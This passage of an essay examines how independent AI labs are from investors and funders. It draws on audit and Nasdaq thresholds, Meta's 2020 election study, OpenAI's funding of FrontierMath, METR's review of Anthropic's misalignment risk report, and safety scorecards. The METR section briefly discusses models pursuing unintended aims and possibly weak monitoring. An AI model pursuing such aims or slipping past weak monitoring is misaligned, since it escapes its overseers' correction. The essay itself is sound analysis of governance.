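The marketplace figures are lower limits because Anthropic has not published each provider's share. Three marketplaces together brought in 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so the largest would have stayed under 15% only if all three had sold nearly equal amounts. The capital figures are rough. Google DeepMind gets all its money from its parent, so it would fail by any of these measures.

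Anthropic has probably exceeded the revenue threshold for two years, the point at which an audit firm would have to consider an outside review. But this measure probably exaggerates Anthropic's dependence, because an audit firm loses all of a client's fees if the client leaves, while Anthropic would keep some of its marketplace customers if it lost the marketplace.

### Nasdaq's tests for directors

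Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has rules about which directors count as independent. A director is not independent if the company has employed them in the past three years, or has paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything other than serving on the board. A director is also not independent if they are an executive of an organisation whose payments to or from the company exceeded the larger of $200,000 and 5% of the recipient's revenue, in the current year or any of the past three.

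Suppose an Amazon executive joined Anthropic's board. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average about $11 billion a year, or 2% of Amazon's 2023 revenue of $575 billion, so they would not disqualify the executive. Payments from Amazon to Anthropic probably would. The executive would fail the independence test if the customer payments that Amazon passes on exceed 5% of Anthropic's revenue and count as payments for services. A test of the lab's independence should compare the relationship with Anthropic's size, because a relationship that looks small next to Amazon looks large next to Anthropic.

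Neither Amazon nor Google has a seat on Anthropic's board, so none of their current executives needs to take this test of director independence. The test reveals little about a lab, since every director could pass while the company depended heavily on Amazon for compute. Nasdaq also doesn't treat share ownership by itself as a reason to doubt a director's independence, because it thinks shareholders have a reason to supervise managers well. But a director who owns shares could have a reason to supervise safety research badly if a finding would lower the share price.

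Anthropic described itself in its prospectus as a "controlled company" because the founders have more than half of the general vote. Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, although their audit committees must still be independent. An exempt company may choose to have an independent majority anyway.

### Is it fair to borrow these thresholds?

Labs could reasonably object that nobody hired them to audit their cloud providers. The law requires auditors to give an opinion that shareholders rely on, whereas a lab can choose to study only its own models and leave the security of Amazon's data centres to Amazon and its regulators. Large audit firms also have hundreds of clients and can replace one they lose, but only a few companies can supply as much compute as a leading lab needs. If no supplier could provide more than 15% of a lab's compute, the lab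 would need at least seven suppliers, more than most labs could find.

The exact threshold is a convention. An audit firm that gets 14% of its fees from one client is hardly more independent than one that gets 16%. Neither the code nor Nasdaq's rules measure how quickly a lab could replace a provider.

Still, labs invite the comparison with auditors when they ask governments and customers to rely on the labs' own safety research. The most useful part of the auditors' rule to borrow is that a firm over the threshold must consider letting an outsider check its work, though it does not have to drop the client at once. A lab that depended heavily on one provider could ask an outside reviewer to examine any research about that provider before publication, along with the proposals the lab had rejected. This would cost far less than finding seven suppliers, and the reviewer would look for the provider's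 influence directly instead of inferring it from a percentage.

### "Independence by permission"

Academic research has no equivalent of the 15% threshold, but outsiders can examine researchers' working terms. A large study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election shows why generous terms may not be enough to ensure independence.

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with 17 outside academics on the study. Meta paid the research costs but did not pay the academics. The academics had the final say over what their papers concluded, and they registered their hypotheses and methods in advance. Meta could review drafts to protect users' privacy and meet its legal obligations, but it could not block a paper over results it disliked. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur.

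In *Independence by permission* (2023), Wagner judged the research by Meta and outside academics rigorous and trustworthy, but did not think the project was a good model for future work between companies and academics. Meta's employees handled the raw data and knew far better than the academics what data existed and what studies were possible. The academics could answer their questions freely, but depended on Meta to learn which questions they could ask. Meta had also chosen to allow the project, and could refuse another.

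These terms were better on payment and publication than most outside researchers get from an AI lab. The weakness was access to data, which affects the choice of questions. But privacy law gave Meta a legitimate reason to keep the raw data to itself, and the experiments would not have happened without its cooperation.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems for testing AI models. Its maker, Epoch AI, released it in November 2024 without mentioning that OpenAI had paid for it. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved about 25% of the problems, compared with about 2% for earlier models. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support around the same time.

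OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions, except for a set that Epoch AI held back for checking. Epoch AI said the two had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the material. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch AI's leaders, said its contract had prevented it from disclosing OpenAI's role until around o3's launch. He admitted that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known of OpenAI's role.

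There is no evidence that OpenAI cheated. The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored lower, about 10%, when Epoch AI tested it, but it was a different model from the one OpenAI had tested in December, and OpenAI may have let the earlier model use more compute. The problem was that people read the December result without knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and seen most of the answers. They might have trusted Epoch AI even if they had known, but they couldn't take OpenAI's role into account when deciding.

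Readers can judge funded work for themselves only if they know who paid for it, so a contract that hides the payment prevents this even if the researchers are careful and the funder never asks for a particular result. FrontierMath also shows that outside groups can depend on labs, just as labs may depend on cloud providers. Evaluators who expect to need a lab's money again have a reason to be cautious about what they publish.

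### METR's review of Anthropic

In October 2026, METR published a review of a risk report in which Anthropic claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

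METR said that examples left out of the public version led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers cannot check this, though there may be good security reasons for withholding the examples. A useful rule for any outside review is that an evaluator who cannot publish evidence can still say, as METR did, whether it would make readers more or less worried.

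METR has said that it does not take payment from labs for its evaluations, although labs have given it free use of their models. Its payment terms are therefore better than Epoch AI's were for FrontierMath, but it depends on labs for access much as Meta's academics did, because a lab that disliked a review could refuse to cooperate with the next one. METR still criticised Anthropic sharply, which is better evidence of its independence than any clause in an agreement.

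The review is also evidence about Anthropic, because the company gave a critic material that made Anthropic's monitoring look worse. The findings concerned Anthropic's models, so the review is weak evidence about investors.

### What scorecards measure

Several groups grade AI labs on safety, and readers may take a good grade as a sign of independence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is the best known. Its 2025 editions graded labs in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and information sharing. They considered whether a lab's legal structure supported its mission, whether outsiders had tested its models or reviewed its evaluations, and whether its whistleblowing policy was public and sound. The 2026 edition again examined whistleblowing and counted labs' safety papers.

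These measures mostly cover formal independence. The 2025 editions did not grade how much of a lab's revenue, capital or compute came from one company. They also did not compare how a lab treated findings about its investors with how it treated findings about others. A lab could improve its grade by publishing a good whistleblowing policy without becoming less dependent on its cloud provider.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index came a little closer to measuring independence. One of the 100 indicators in its first edition, in 2023, was whether a developer disclosed who owned the hardware used to build its model. But the indicator rewarded only disclosure, so a lab that openly rented everything from one provider would have scored as well on it as a lab that openly used five.

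Both scorecards could also include questions about the largest provider's share of each lab's revenue and compute, the number of finished studies the lab has not released, and the terms on which outsiders test its models. If a lab refused to answer, its refusal would at least be public.

### A checklist

Outsiders can look for formal independence, meaning rules that would let a lab resist an investor, and demonstrated independence, meaning occasions when the lab acted independently despite having something to lose. Both are worth checking, because a lab with good rules may never have needed them, and a lab that once published an awkward result may not do so again.

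A negative finding about an investor's product is the most informative single example of a lab's independence, provided the finding names the investor and is published as quickly as the lab's findings about other companies.

| Question | Formal independence | Demonstrated independence |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls the lab? | Cloud investors cannot elect directors or remove the body that does | The board has gone against an investor's known wishes |
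| Could it change provider? | Its contracts allow it to use several | It has moved important work from one to another |
| Who chooses the questions? | People outside management can approve some projects | Its project log shows that it approves investor-sensitive proposals as often as others of equal promise |
| Who decides what to publish? | Researchers have a written right to publish by a fixed date | It has published an adverse finding about an investor's product on time |
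| Can outsiders check? | Evaluators take no payment from the lab and can disclose what it withheld | An evaluator has criticised the lab publicly and kept its access |
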